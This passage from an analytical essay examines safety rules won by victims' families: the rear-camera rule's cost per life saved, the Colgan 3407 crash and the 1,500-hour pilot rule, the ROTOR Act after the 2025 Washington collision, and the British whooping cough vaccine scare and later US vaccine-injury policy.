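A camera would add about $44 to the cost of a car with a suitable screen and about $137 to the cost of one without. The rule would affect about 4.3 million of the 16 million new vehicles each year, at a total annual cost of $546 million to $620 million.

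Dividing $546 million by 13 to 15 deaths gives $36 million to $42 million per death prevented. But that leaves out injuries, which NHTSA converted into fractions of a life according to their severity. Deaths and injuries together came to 20 to 30 "equivalent lives" a year. Subtracting roughly $50 million in avoided property damage from a cost of about $550 million leaves $500 million. Dividing that by 30 and by 20 gives about $17 million and $25 million per equivalent life. NHTSA used more exact figures and got a range of $15.9 million to $26.3 million.

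At the time, the Transportation Department valued a statistical life at about $9 million (Sunstein 2014, *The Limits of Quantification*). By that standard, the rule cost about two to three times too much. NHTSA estimated the rule's total benefits at $265 million to $396 million a year. In the agency's main estimate, costs exceeded benefits by $202 million or $281 million, depending on how heavily it discounted future benefits.

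NHTSA issued the rule anyway and gave several reasons. Many victims were very young, and some research suggested people value a child's life more than an adult's. Children, disabled people and the elderly often could not protect themselves. In many cases the driver was the victim's own parent, and the agency thought the standard value of a life did not capture that horror. Cameras would also make parking easier. The agency put no dollar value on any of these benefits.

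### Can the other benefits make up the difference?

Sunstein was not a neutral judge of this reasoning, since from 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In 2009, NHTSA officials brought him early figures on mirrors, sensors and cameras. The estimated costs of all three exceeded their benefits, and cameras had the largest net cost, so the usual advice would have been to choose mirrors. But mirrors would have done almost nothing, and he encouraged the agency to look carefully at cameras, over the objections of some of his staff. In his coauthored work on availability cascades, he had also called for better insulating civil servants from public alarm.

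In his 2014 article, he criticized NHTSA for listing unmeasured benefits without asking how large they would have to be to justify the costs. He proposed a breakeven analysis, which means calculating the gap between costs and measured benefits, then judging whether the unmeasured benefits could plausibly fill it.

Sunstein first supposed that easier driving was worth at least $30 a car. A draft of the article multiplies this by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, but the correct answer is $1.8 million. The rule would actually affect 4.3 million cars, which would make the benefit about $130 million. He then doubled the value of a young child's life to $18 million, in line with research on what parents would pay, and this added $45 million. The two benefits total $175 million, not quite enough to close even the smaller gap of $202 million.

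Even at $18 million each, the children's lives make up less than a quarter of the difference. The rule would save about five young children a year, so, leaving injuries aside, each life would have to be worth about $50 million to close the smaller gap. Some people would accept that figure, especially if it included a parent's lifelong guilt. But it is more than five times the value the department used for everyone else, and a similar argument could justify very expensive rules against many other dangers to children.

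The stronger economic case for the rule is convenience. If a child's life is valued at $18 million, the rule breaks even when easier driving and parking are worth $36 to $55 to the average buyer. In a survey that Sunstein reported in 2019, about 56 percent of consumers said they would demand at least $300 to buy a car without a camera, and fewer than 6 percent would accept $50 or less. Almost everyone in the latter group owned a car without one. Sunstein concluded that drivers do not appreciate cameras until they have used them, which would explain why some had not bought them voluntarily.

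The survey probably overstates the benefit, since people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. The rule also applied to the cars least likely to have cameras already, and buyers of those cars may have valued cameras less. Still, $55 is a small amount, and the benefit probably exceeded it. If so, the law named after Cameron Gulbransen was worth its cost largely because it made parking easier, though that was not why his family had campaigned for it.

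Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, was less confident in the method. In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) warned that officials who already favor or oppose a rule can find numbers to support their view, and that a breakeven test can make those numbers look more reliable than they are. A guess of $30 a car is open to this criticism. He also worried that officials would overlook rare disasters, such as a tsunami that causes a nuclear meltdown, because they would leave the least likely and most serious outcomes out of their estimates. Backovers are common enough to count, so that problem hardly affects the camera rule, but it would matter a great deal for a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

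### What else the money could have done

Spending $500 million on safety measures that cost $9 million per life would save about 55 lives a year, 25 to 35 more than the rule's 20 to 30 equivalent lives. But NHTSA could not have spent the money on anything else, because it came from car buyers, who paid an average of about $130 each for the cameras. Without the rule, most buyers would have kept the money or spent it on something unrelated to safety.

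NHTSA considered requiring cameras only in pickups, SUVs and vans, which made up 43 percent of light vehicles but accounted for 70 percent of backover deaths. In 2010 the agency estimated that this narrower rule would cost $9.6 million to $12.5 million per equivalent life saved, compared with $11.8 million to $14.6 million for cameras in all vehicles.

Those averages don't show how expensive it was to include ordinary cars. Adding them raised the installation cost by about $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion a year and reduced property damage by another $225 million. The department valued a life at $6.1 million at the time, so its benefit figures imply about 60 additional equivalent lives saved, each of which would have cost $14 million to $17 million.

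Cameron died under an SUV, so a rule limited to light trucks would have covered a death like his. But it would not have applied to ordinary cars, which killed about 60 people a year while reversing, some of whom a camera could have saved. NHTSA decided that the act did not allow it to exempt any vehicle type that Congress had covered.

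## The families of Colgan Air Flight 3407 and the 1,500-hour pilot rule

Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on February 12, 2009, killing 50 people. Nobody had to compile a list of the dead, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent a year determining the cause. The victims' families then helped persuade Congress to pass a wide-ranging airline safety act. Its best-known provision requires airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, though both pilots of Flight 3407 had more than that.

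### What the investigators found

Colgan was a regional airline that flew short routes for Continental Airlines. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes how Flight 3407, slowing to land, lost nearly 50 knots in less than half a minute without either pilot reacting. A device called a stick shaker then vibrated the control columns to warn of a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle for the air to flow smoothly over it, and it loses lift. Pilots should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added power but pulled the nose up. An automatic system pushed the nose down three times, and he overrode it. The plane hit a house about 27 seconds after the first warning. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died.

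The plane had no mechanical fault and ice had barely affected it, according to the NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022), a list of the investigators' 46 conclusions. The captain caused the stall by pulling on the controls. His reaction suggested that he was startled and confused, and standard training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall.

The captain had also failed four official flight tests since 1991. He had failed three of them by the time he applied to Colgan in 2005 but disclosed only one, and Colgan did not use all the records available to it. That year, the NTSB urged regulators to require airlines to obtain records of failed tests before hiring a pilot.

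Both pilots were probably tired. A colleague had seen the captain asleep in the crew room that morning, and the copilot had traveled overnight from Seattle on cargo flights. The NTSB could not determine how much fatigue had contributed and did not include it in the official cause.

The NTSB made 25 new recommendations, covering stall training, low-speed alarms, leadership, training records and the fatigue of pilots who commute long distances, but none was for more flight hours.

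### What the families won

Beverly Eckert, a passenger, had lost her husband in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had campaigned for the commission that investigated them. Two of her sisters became leading members of the Families of Continental Flight 3407. The group attended the NTSB's hearings and made dozens of trips to Washington, often dressed in red. Its slogan was "one level of safety," meaning that regional airlines should meet the same standards as major ones.

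Captains already needed 1,500 hours, but first officers could start with 250. In early 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, asked for comments on whether to raise the standard. Its notice pointed out that the first officer of Flight 3407 had had fewer than 1,500 hours when Colgan hired her, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. That summer, Congress added the families' measures to a bill that extended the FAA's funding. Both chambers passed it within two days, and President Obama signed it on August 1, when the old funding was due to run out. The *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* had several main parts:

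- **Hours.** Every airline pilot, including first officers, would need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours.
- **Rest.** The FAA had to write new limits on flying and duty time, based on research into fatigue.
- **Training.** The FAA had to address the NTSB's recommendations on training crews.
- **Records.** Airlines would have to check a new federal database of pilots' failed tests, training evaluations and dismissals before hiring anyone.
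- **Oversight.** The FAA would inspect regional airlines at least once a year, without a fixed schedule.

Congress provided that the certificate requirement would apply from August 2013 even if the FAA missed its deadlines. The other reforms depended on the FAA to act, and it did not issue its final rule on the records database until 2021.

The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) addressed the causes of the crash much better. It required training in stall recovery and in monitoring the instruments, and extra training for pilots who had performed poorly. The FAA had been working on it since 2004, so the crash may have sped up a reform that was already coming.

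### Would 1,500 hours have prevented the crash?

The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, so the 1,500-hour rule would not have barred either of them from flying that night. It could have made a difference when Colgan hired them.

The first officer had 1,470 hours when she joined, 30 short of the new minimum. The FAA assumes pilots can fly about 500 hours a year outside the airlines, so the rule would have delayed her by about three weeks.

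The captain had 618 flight hours when he joined Colgan in September 2005. At the same rate, he would have needed another 21 months to reach 1,500, which would have delayed his hiring until mid-2007. Colgan promoted him to captain after two years, so he would still have been a first officer when the plane crashed in February 2009. This is the best argument that the rule could have prevented the crash, but it depends on the delay to his career, not on what the extra hours would have taught him. He would probably have flown those hours in small planes, which do not have the warning system he misunderstood.

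The first officer's experience shows that total flight hours can be a poor guide to the conditions a pilot has flown in. She had spent much of her time before joining Colgan as a flight instructor around Phoenix, and only six of her 1,470 hours were in real conditions that required flying by instruments. A few minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had "never seen icing conditions" before she flew for Colgan.

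Congress had anticipated this problem. The act called for some of the 1,500 hours to be in difficult conditions. The FAA met this requirement with a course of 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator, so a pilot can still reach 1,500 hours almost entirely in good weather.

### The evidence on flight hours

The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the regulation that carried out the certificate requirement, put its cost at $6.4 billion. Under benefits, the agency wrote "No Identifiable Accident Benefits." It had examined accidents in which the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours and attributed them to other problems, which better training would address.

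The FAA lowered the cost by letting some pilots qualify with fewer flight hours. Military pilots need 750 hours, graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation 1,000, and those with a two-year aviation degree 1,250. These exemptions save about $2.3 billion, leaving a net cost of $4.1 billion. If better-qualified first officers had prevented every accident the agency examined, the benefit would have been $16 million. That is less than half of 1 percent of the net cost, or about 1 percent if future costs are discounted. The rear-camera rule cost at most about twice its measured benefits.

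The training requirements the FAA added did much better, with estimated benefits of $577 million and costs of $313 million. But most of the gain was at charter and commuter operators. For the airlines, benefits were only slightly higher than costs.

The FAA's finding does not prove that experience is worthless. The agency thought the full set of new requirements might have helped prevent 31 airline accidents, and seven of these (23 percent) involved first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours. If such first officers flew on well under 23 percent of all flights, they were overrepresented in these accidents. The agency also concluded that more experience would have changed the outcome of three accidents. But in all three, the captain also fell short of a new minimum of 1,000 hours in airline operations, so the effect of the first officer's hours can't be separated from the effect of the captain's.

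New pilots' performance in airline training provides more evidence. The FAA cited a "pilot source study" in deciding which pilots could qualify with fewer hours, and noted that those groups had traditionally done best in initial training. University researchers carried out the study, and aviation programs like theirs benefit from the exemption because it gives students a reason to enroll. Pilots who do well in training also may not have fewer accidents.

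The head of the FAA told Congress that raising total hours without regard to their quality was the wrong approach, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank critical of the rule. The Air Current, an aviation news site, doubts that anyone will establish a clear link between hours and accidents, because pilots' experience varies so much. It suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by giving pilots more power to push back. This is plausible, since the first officer of Flight 3407 said on the cockpit recording that she had earned $15,800 the previous year, and a better-paid pilot might have lived closer to work or slept in a hotel.

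### Fewer pilots

Regional airlines blame the rule for a shortage of pilots that has forced them to cut service to small cities. The FAA agreed in 2013 that fewer people were learning to fly and qualifying as commercial pilots or instructors. But the decline had begun ten years earlier, so the rule could not have started it. Low pay may also have discouraged people from spending heavily on flight training.

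All the main participants in this argument have a financial interest in it. Airlines benefit from a larger supply of pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union and an ally of the families, benefits when pilots are scarce, because airlines then have to pay them more.

If the airlines are even partly right, the rule could increase road deaths, because some people who lose their local flights will drive instead, and driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying. Those killed would be statistical victims. Their families could not link the deaths to the rule, so they would not come to Washington to oppose it.

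### The safety record

The families reply that airlines have been much safer since the crash. After the crash in February 2009, no American passenger airline covered by the rule had an accident that killed more than one person until January 2025. ALPA (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the new requirement and says that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024.

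Safety did improve, but the dates don't fit the claim that the rule caused the improvement. ALPA starts counting in 2010, when Congress passed the act, but the certificate requirement took effect in August 2013. By then, passenger airlines had gone four and a half years without a major crash while they could still hire first officers with 250 hours.

Many of the earlier deaths also had nothing to do with pilots' experience. A fuel tank explosion killed 230 people on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, a cargo fire killed 110 on ValuJet Flight 592 the same year, and a failed part in the tail killed 88 on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. These three crashes account for more than a third of ALPA's total. Over the same decades, airlines introduced better collision and terrain warnings and began to analyze data from routine flights to find problems before they caused accidents. Many European airlines hire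 first officers with only a few hundred hours, and those airlines have also had very few fatal crashes.

A 2019 crash suggests that another part of the act, a database of pilot records, deserved more urgency. An Atlas Air cargo plane went down in Texas, killing three people, after its first officer reacted wrongly to an accidental change in the autopilot's mode. He had about 5,000 hours of flight time, so the 1,500-hour rule could not have prevented the crash. He had also failed tests at earlier employers and concealed some of his history when he applied to Atlas. The NTSB listed the FAA's delay in setting up the database among the contributing factors, and a working database might have prevented the crash.

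### Why the rule is hard to change

Congress wrote the 1,500-hour general minimum into law, so the FAA can't lower it, though it can grant credit for academic courses. In 2012 the agency asked about a separate license for airline first officers, based on demonstrated skills and training in a two-pilot cockpit, and just over half of respondents favored it. Boeing described graduates of such programs abroad as highly competent. The Families of Continental Flight 3407 opposed the idea, and the FAA did not commit to pursuing it, citing limited data.

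In 2022, Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own training program qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. ALPA objected that this would undermine "the most effective U.S. aviation safety law in U.S. history," the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA refused the request.

Some members of Congress challenged the rule again in 2023, when work began on a new law to reauthorize the FAA. They wanted to let pilots count more simulator time toward the 1,500 hours. The families returned to the Capitol to oppose the change, and the dispute held up the bill in a Senate committee. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a former Army helicopter pilot, warned her colleagues that weakening the rule would mean "blood on your hands." The law that President Biden signed in May 2024 did not change the requirement.

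After the Buffalo crash, the NTSB had recommended more realistic simulator training for stalls, because crews cannot safely practice a full stall in an airliner. An hour of this training would probably have helped the captain more than an hour in a small plane. The proposal did not require pilots to spend the extra time on stalls, so the families had some reason to be suspicious, but Congress could have added that requirement.

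A legislator who votes to relax such a rule takes a personal risk. After the next crash, opponents will blame the change whether or not it had any effect, and the people who benefited from cheaper training or more flights will not defend it. The families, however, return whenever Congress reconsiders the law. Their persistence protects good rules from industry lobbying, but it also makes a poorly aimed rule very hard to fix.

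### The 2025 collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines jet collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The victims' families campaigned for equipment that lets pilots see where other aircraft are. One part, ADS-B Out, broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the other, ADS-B In, shows pilots the positions of aircraft around them. Regulations generally require only ADS-B Out for aircraft near busy airports.

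The Army had left the helicopter's broadcasting system off for security reasons, although the helicopter was only on a training flight, and investigators found that the system did not work anyway. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). According to press accounts collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, ADS-B In could have given a warning up to a minute before impact.

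In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the equipment. The Pentagon then raised last-minute concerns, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers, air collision victim families urge US House to pass aviation safety* (2026). In February 2026 the bill failed in the House, where it needed a two-thirds majority. AIN (2026) reported that Homendy rejected the charge that the bill was "emotional legislation," pointing out that the FAA had had more than two decades to act. In April the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026).

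Negotiators announced a compromise on December 7, 2026. It requires ADS-B In, stops the military from turning off its broadcasts on routine flights, and orders a review of helicopter routes near airports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for the equipment. Congressional leaders expected to include the agreement in a year-end package, but neither chamber had voted on it.

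This remedy fits its cause much better than the 1,500-hour rule did. The investigators themselves recommended the equipment, and it would have given both crews information they lacked. But the helicopter route was also dangerous, because it crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways without ensuring enough separation. *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA quickly restricted helicopters there and later barred controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other. Those steps required no act of Congress and reduced the danger years before the new equipment could. But AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a task group still found safety gaps around the airport, including an unresolved conflict over the altitudes of its routes.

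## The whooping cough vaccine: a campaign that blamed the wrong cause

Federal investigators had established why Flight 3407 crashed before Congress passed a law in response. In the 1970s, British parents who believed vaccines had damaged their children's brains had no such investigation to rely on, and many doctors refused to consider the possibility. The parents listed cases themselves, and most parents blamed the vaccine against whooping cough (pertussis), a bacterial infection that can kill babies. They won a compensation law, but vaccination fell by more than half during their campaign and the disease returned. Later research suggests the vaccine caused few of the injuries, if any.

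### Rosemary Fox's list

Rosemary Fox's daughter Helen began having fits soon after a polio vaccination in the early 1960s. At eleven, she had a mental age of three. In 1973 Fox and Renee Lennon, another mother who blamed the polio vaccine, founded the Association of Parents of Vaccine Damaged Children. *A Disability Act?* (Millward, 2016) describes how they collected medical details from members and eventually had hundreds of possible cases. About two-thirds of the members blamed the whooping cough vaccine, and some doctors had begun to doubt it too. The association made a tactical decision to concentrate on that vaccine.

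In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, published a paper on some three dozen children they had treated over 11 years for neurological illnesses that began soon after a dose of the vaccine. Prabhu (2025), in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, reports that 12 of the children had shown signs of trouble, such as convulsions, before the vaccination. The doctors had no comparison group and acknowledged that an illness in infancy can follow an inoculation by chance, but they concluded that the vaccine was probably to blame in these cases.

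Newspapers and television took up the story. The association had an ally in Parliament, Jack Ashley, who had fought for compensation for children harmed by thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. In 1977 Ashley sent four children's histories to the parliamentary ombudsman. One boy began having fits after his second dose, and a doctor gave him a third anyway. The ombudsman did not fully accept the association's view of the cause, but he agreed that parents and doctors needed better advice about which children should not have the vaccine.

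The share of children vaccinated fell from 70 to 80 percent in 1973 to less than 40 percent in 1976, according to *Benefits and risks of immunization against pertussis* (1979). By 1978 it was about 30 percent, and as low as 9 percent in some areas.

The association, which did not oppose vaccination, was only one reason for the fall. Gordon Stewart, a professor of public health, claimed that catching whooping cough was safer than having the vaccine. In a 1977 survey, 47 of 97 family doctors said they would not recommend the vaccine unless a parent asked. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* (Baker, 2003) traces such doubts, among doctors as well as the public, back to the compulsory vaccination laws of the nineteenth century. The government's vaccine advisers called for a publicity campaign, but the health secretary, David Ennals, decided to wait for better evidence.

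Between 1977 and 1979, doctors reported more than 102,500 cases of whooping cough, and an estimated 36 children died, most of them babies. Two more epidemics followed. These deaths need the same scrutiny as the vaccine injuries. Whooping cough had killed 13 people in 1974, when far more children were protected, so some of the 36 would probably have died anyway. But Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*, note that official figures miss many cases of the disease, and they may have missed some deaths too.

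### Payments for damaged children

Ennals warned his colleagues that refusing compensation was "undermining our reputation as a caring government." In June 1977 the government accepted the principle of compensation, partly to placate Ashley and partly to reassure parents that the state would help if something went wrong. Under the Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979, it paid £10,000 to people whom vaccination had left at least 80 percent disabled, as measured on a scale taken from industrial injuries. The scheme made payments for 349 children in 1979 and 255 in 1980.

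Families did not have to prove that the vaccine was the only cause. A health minister later warned that the number of payments was a poor guide to the vaccine's risk, because officials had judged each case in hindsight, on the balance of probabilities.

The epidemic probably did more than the promise of money to change parents' minds. In December 1977, when there were 1,200 new cases a week, so many parents wanted the vaccine that supplies ran short. Coverage reached 92 percent in 1992. Gangarosa and colleagues attribute this to a national study that confirmed the vaccine's value and to bonuses for family doctors who met vaccination targets.

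### Lawsuits in the United States

In 1982 an American television film, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus for seizures and permanent brain damage. That year Barbara Loe Fisher helped found a parents' group with the same initials as the vaccine, Dissatisfied Parents Together. Like Fox's association, it said it was not against vaccination. It wanted safer vaccines, more research on bad reactions, more information for parents and money for injured children.

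American vaccination rates held up much better than Britain's, largely because schools required the vaccine. But families sued the manufacturers, and by 1984 two of the three had stopped making it. That December, federal health officials warned of shortages.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Before suing a manufacturer, an injured person must file a claim against the health secretary in a special court, where nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a child's case matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows another cause.

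The program had awarded $4.6 billion by May 2023. That total does not prove widespread harm, because about 60 percent of the compensation comes from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. In 1990 James Cherry, a pediatrician and infectious disease specialist, complained that the program had "legitimized" mistaken ideas about causation. His complaint has some merit, but a program that demanded firm proof in every case would also turn away some people whom vaccines had injured.

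### How a coincidence looks like an injury

Epilepsy often begins in the same months that babies receive their vaccines. For example, infantile spasms, a severe form of epilepsy, affect 2.5 to 4 in every 10,000 babies and most often begin between four and six months of age, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Effects of Pertussis and Rubella Vaccines* (1991). They begin within the first year in 85 to 90 percent of cases.

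Suppose 600,000 babies are born in a country each year, 80 percent of them get three doses of a vaccine in their first year, and the vaccine has no effect on spasms.

- At the lower base rate of 0.25 per 1,000, 150 of the babies will develop infantile spasms, about 130 of them in the first year.
- The seven days after each dose add up to three weeks out of 52. If spasms are equally likely to begin in any week, 130 × 3/52 = 7.5 cases would fall in those weeks if every baby had the vaccine.
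- With 80 percent coverage, the number is 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.

Each year, therefore, six families would see their baby's spasms begin within a week of a harmless vaccination. Over 11 years that makes 66 families, more than the number of children in the Great Ormond Street paper. That paper covered a single hospital but several kinds of illness.

The real number of coincidences would be higher, because spasms are concentrated in the months when babies have their doses and other forms of epilepsy also begin in infancy. Counting illnesses that began within two weeks of a dose, as some published reports did, would roughly double the total.

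A family whose baby's fits began six weeks after a dose had much less reason to join the association, and a family whose baby had never had the vaccine had no reason to. The list therefore consisted mostly of cases in which fits began soon after a dose. It could not show whether fits were more common just after a dose than at other times, which is the comparison that matters. A list of suicides among chatbot users has the same limitation.

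The parents' suspicion was still reasonable. The vaccine often caused fever, which in rare cases brought on a convulsion. Studies found no lasting harm from those convulsions, but a parent who had watched one had good reason to fear something worse. Many of the children had been healthy until then and had no family history of epilepsy.

### Reports that anyone can file

The 1986 act also required doctors to report certain illnesses after vaccination. In 1990 the government set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone, including parents and lawyers, without proof that a vaccine was responsible. It is meant to warn investigators early of possible problems, which they can then test. In 1999, reports of blocked bowels in babies helped lead to the withdrawal of a new vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection.

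VAERS cannot show how often vaccines cause harm, but people who oppose vaccines often cite its totals as if it could. The Institute of Medicine points out that doctors are more likely to report an illness after a vaccine that is already under suspicion, so publicity can increase the count even if nothing else has changed.

Such systems also miss most of the cases that follow vaccination by chance. Between 1978 and 1990, an earlier federal system received 58 reports of infantile spasms within 28 days of a whooping cough vaccination, while public programs gave about 80 million doses. If half of those doses went to babies under one, the base rate implies that about 670 cases would have begun within 28 days by chance, more than ten times the number reported. The 58 reports are therefore not evidence that the vaccine caused spasms or that it was safe.

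### Testing the vaccine

In 1970 Denmark changed the ages at which babies received the whooping cough vaccine from 5, 6, 7 and 15 months to 5 weeks, 9 weeks and 10 months. If the vaccine had caused many cases of infantile spasms, the usual age at which they began should have changed too, but it stayed between four and six months. One of the two Danish studies was so small that, even if the vaccine had caused 29 percent of cases, it would have had only about an even chance of detecting this. The result is strong evidence that the vaccine did not cause most cases, but it could not rule out a rare effect.

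Britain's National Childhood Encephalopathy Study, which ran from 1976 to 1979, was much larger. Researchers compared the vaccination records of 1,000 young children hospitalised with serious neurological illnesses to those of similar children. Only 35 of the 1,000 had received the whooping cough vaccine in the week before they fell ill. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused one serious acute illness for every 110,000 doses and one case of lasting damage for every 310,000.

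Even if those figures are right, the danger was far smaller than campaigners feared. At the 1.44 million doses a year in the example above, the vaccine would permanently damage fewer than five babies a year. In 1973 a member of the government's vaccine committee said he had evidence of about 80 cases a year.

The study also included children who had received a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus only. In the week after a dose, the risk of infantile spasms was 1.2 times the normal level with the whooping cough component and 1.3 times without it, and both increases could have been due to chance. In the next three weeks, the risk was below normal for both vaccines. This suggests that the whooping cough component was not responsible, though either vaccine could still have sometimes brought on spasms a little early.

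Researchers visited the children again about ten years after their illness. Miller, Madge and colleagues (1993), in *Pertussis immunisation and serious acute neurological illnesses in children*, found that children who had died or had lasting problems were 5.5 times as likely as the comparison children to have had a recent dose. But this result depended on only 12 cases, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 23.7. Miller and colleagues wrote that nobody could determine the vaccine's role in any individual case.

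Cherry had already called brain damage from the vaccine a myth in 1990, which was a little too confident, at least about short-term illness. According to ACIP's *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States*, the Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favored a causal link with acute encephalopathy, a sudden disturbance of brain function. A 1994 review published by the National Academies found too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine caused lasting damage, except for children who had a serious acute illness within a week of a dose. A 2006 study of more than two million children found no increased risk of encephalopathy. If the vaccine ever caused permanent damage, it did so too rarely to account for most of the association's list.

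Genetic testing eventually explained some cases. Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues (2006), in *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*, studied 14 people whose first seizure came within 72 hours of a vaccination and whose families or doctors blamed the vaccine. Eleven had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene that affects how nerve cells fire. Most of these eleven had a severe epilepsy now known as Dravet syndrome, which begins in the first year of life in babies who have been developing normally.

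In all nine cases where the researchers could test both parents, neither carried the mutation. It had arisen for the first time in the child, which explains why there was usually no family history. Fourteen people are too few to show what share of all supposed vaccine injuries had a genetic cause, and the study could not rule out that vaccination sometimes triggered the first seizure. But Berkovic and colleagues argue that children with these mutations would have developed epilepsy whatever the vaccine contained, since such mutations had not turned up in hundreds of healthy people.

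### What the campaigns gained and cost

Gangarosa and colleagues compared countries that kept vaccination rates high with countries where opposition disrupted vaccination. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times rarer where rates stayed high. In Japan, two babies died within 24 hours of a dose, and the government suspended the vaccine. The share of infants vaccinated fell from nearly 80 percent in 1974 to 10 percent in 1976. Japan recorded no whooping cough deaths in 1974, but 41 deaths and more than 13,000 cases in 1979.

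The comparison is better evidence that the vaccine worked than that campaigns caused the epidemics. It classes West Germany as a country with disrupted vaccination, but coverage there was steady at about 11 percent, apparently because doctors saw whooping cough as a normal childhood illness. Swedish pediatricians lost confidence in the vaccine partly because vaccinated children were catching the disease. The United States is classed as a high-coverage country, even though it had lawsuits and a television film about the vaccine. A frightening campaign seems to have done less damage where schools required vaccination and doctors firmly supported it.

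Gangarosa and colleagues also credit the campaigns with better monitoring of side effects, compensation programs and a demand for safer vaccines. The case for compensation is strong even though the campaigners were probably wrong about whooping cough. A 1973 article in the *British Medical Journal* argued that if the state asks people to accept a small risk partly for everyone's benefit, it should compensate those who are harmed. Other vaccines have caused serious injuries, and in the 1950s a faulty batch of American polio vaccine exposed thousands of children to live virus.

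The new whooping cough vaccine was a more mixed gain. Japan introduced it in 1981, and the United States, Britain and most other rich countries later followed. It contains a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of the whole killed organism, and it causes fewer fevers and less pain. But it protects people less well, and whooping cough has increased again in countries that use it. Giving up some protection for a gentler vaccine might be sensible if it persuades more parents to vaccinate, but it was a poor way to prevent brain damage that the old vaccine rarely or never caused.

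The people the vaccine saved are harder to count. Whooping cough killed about 1,000 people a year in England and Wales in the 1940s, about 100 in 1957, when national vaccination began, and 13 in 1974. Most of the fall came before the national program, so better living conditions and medical care probably explain much of it. But if vaccination caused half of the fall after 1957, it was saving more than 40 lives a year by 1974. Nobody could identify the children it had saved, so their parents had no reason to form an association or write to Parliament.

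Many victims of the fall in vaccination were also hard to identify. A baby too young to have had all three doses could catch whooping cough from an older child, and the family would rarely know whether that child's parents had refused the vaccine because of the scare.

### Vaccine-injury policy in 2025 and 2026

People who believe that vaccines often cause serious injury have recently gained influence over the American compensation program. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, had earlier founded an anti-vaccine group, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. He has cut short the terms of at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the program, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel*.

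In 2025 Kennedy also dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the government on which vaccines to recommend. That December, Aaron Siri, a lawyer whose firm handles vaccine-injury claims, spoke to the new committee about the childhood vaccine schedule. A new charter in April 2026 listed "recovery from serious vaccine injuries" as relevant expertise. According to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), this closely matched a petition from Siri, who had asked for at least two seats for people with experience of treating or advocating for injured patients. CIDRAP reported that Kennedy revised the charter again in May, replacing specific requirements for several disciplines with a call for a balanced range of expertise.

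The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) describes a larger change, made in January 2026, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, without consulting ACIP. The whooping cough vaccine was not one of them. In March a federal judge put the new schedule on hold, and the government appealed. If the schedule takes effect, Kennedy could try to remove some of the six from the compensation program, though it is unclear whether he has that power. People who believed those vaccines had injured them could then sue the manufacturers directly, as families did in the early 1980s.

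Lawyers for people seeking compensation want Kennedy to add injuries to the program's official table and have threatened to sue if he refuses. They argue that the law requires him to include injuries that studies have found "associated with" a vaccine. An association in a well-controlled study can be good evidence of harm, but one in a weaker study may only reflect coincidences in timing.

If the table listed an injury that the vaccine does not cause, those coincidences would officially count as vaccine injuries. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. If 90 percent of those babies had three doses in their first year, and the table listed infantile spasms within a week of a dose, the earlier calculation implies that about 40 cases a year would qualify by chance.

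## Fallout in children's teeth: when a visible harm stood in for nuclear war

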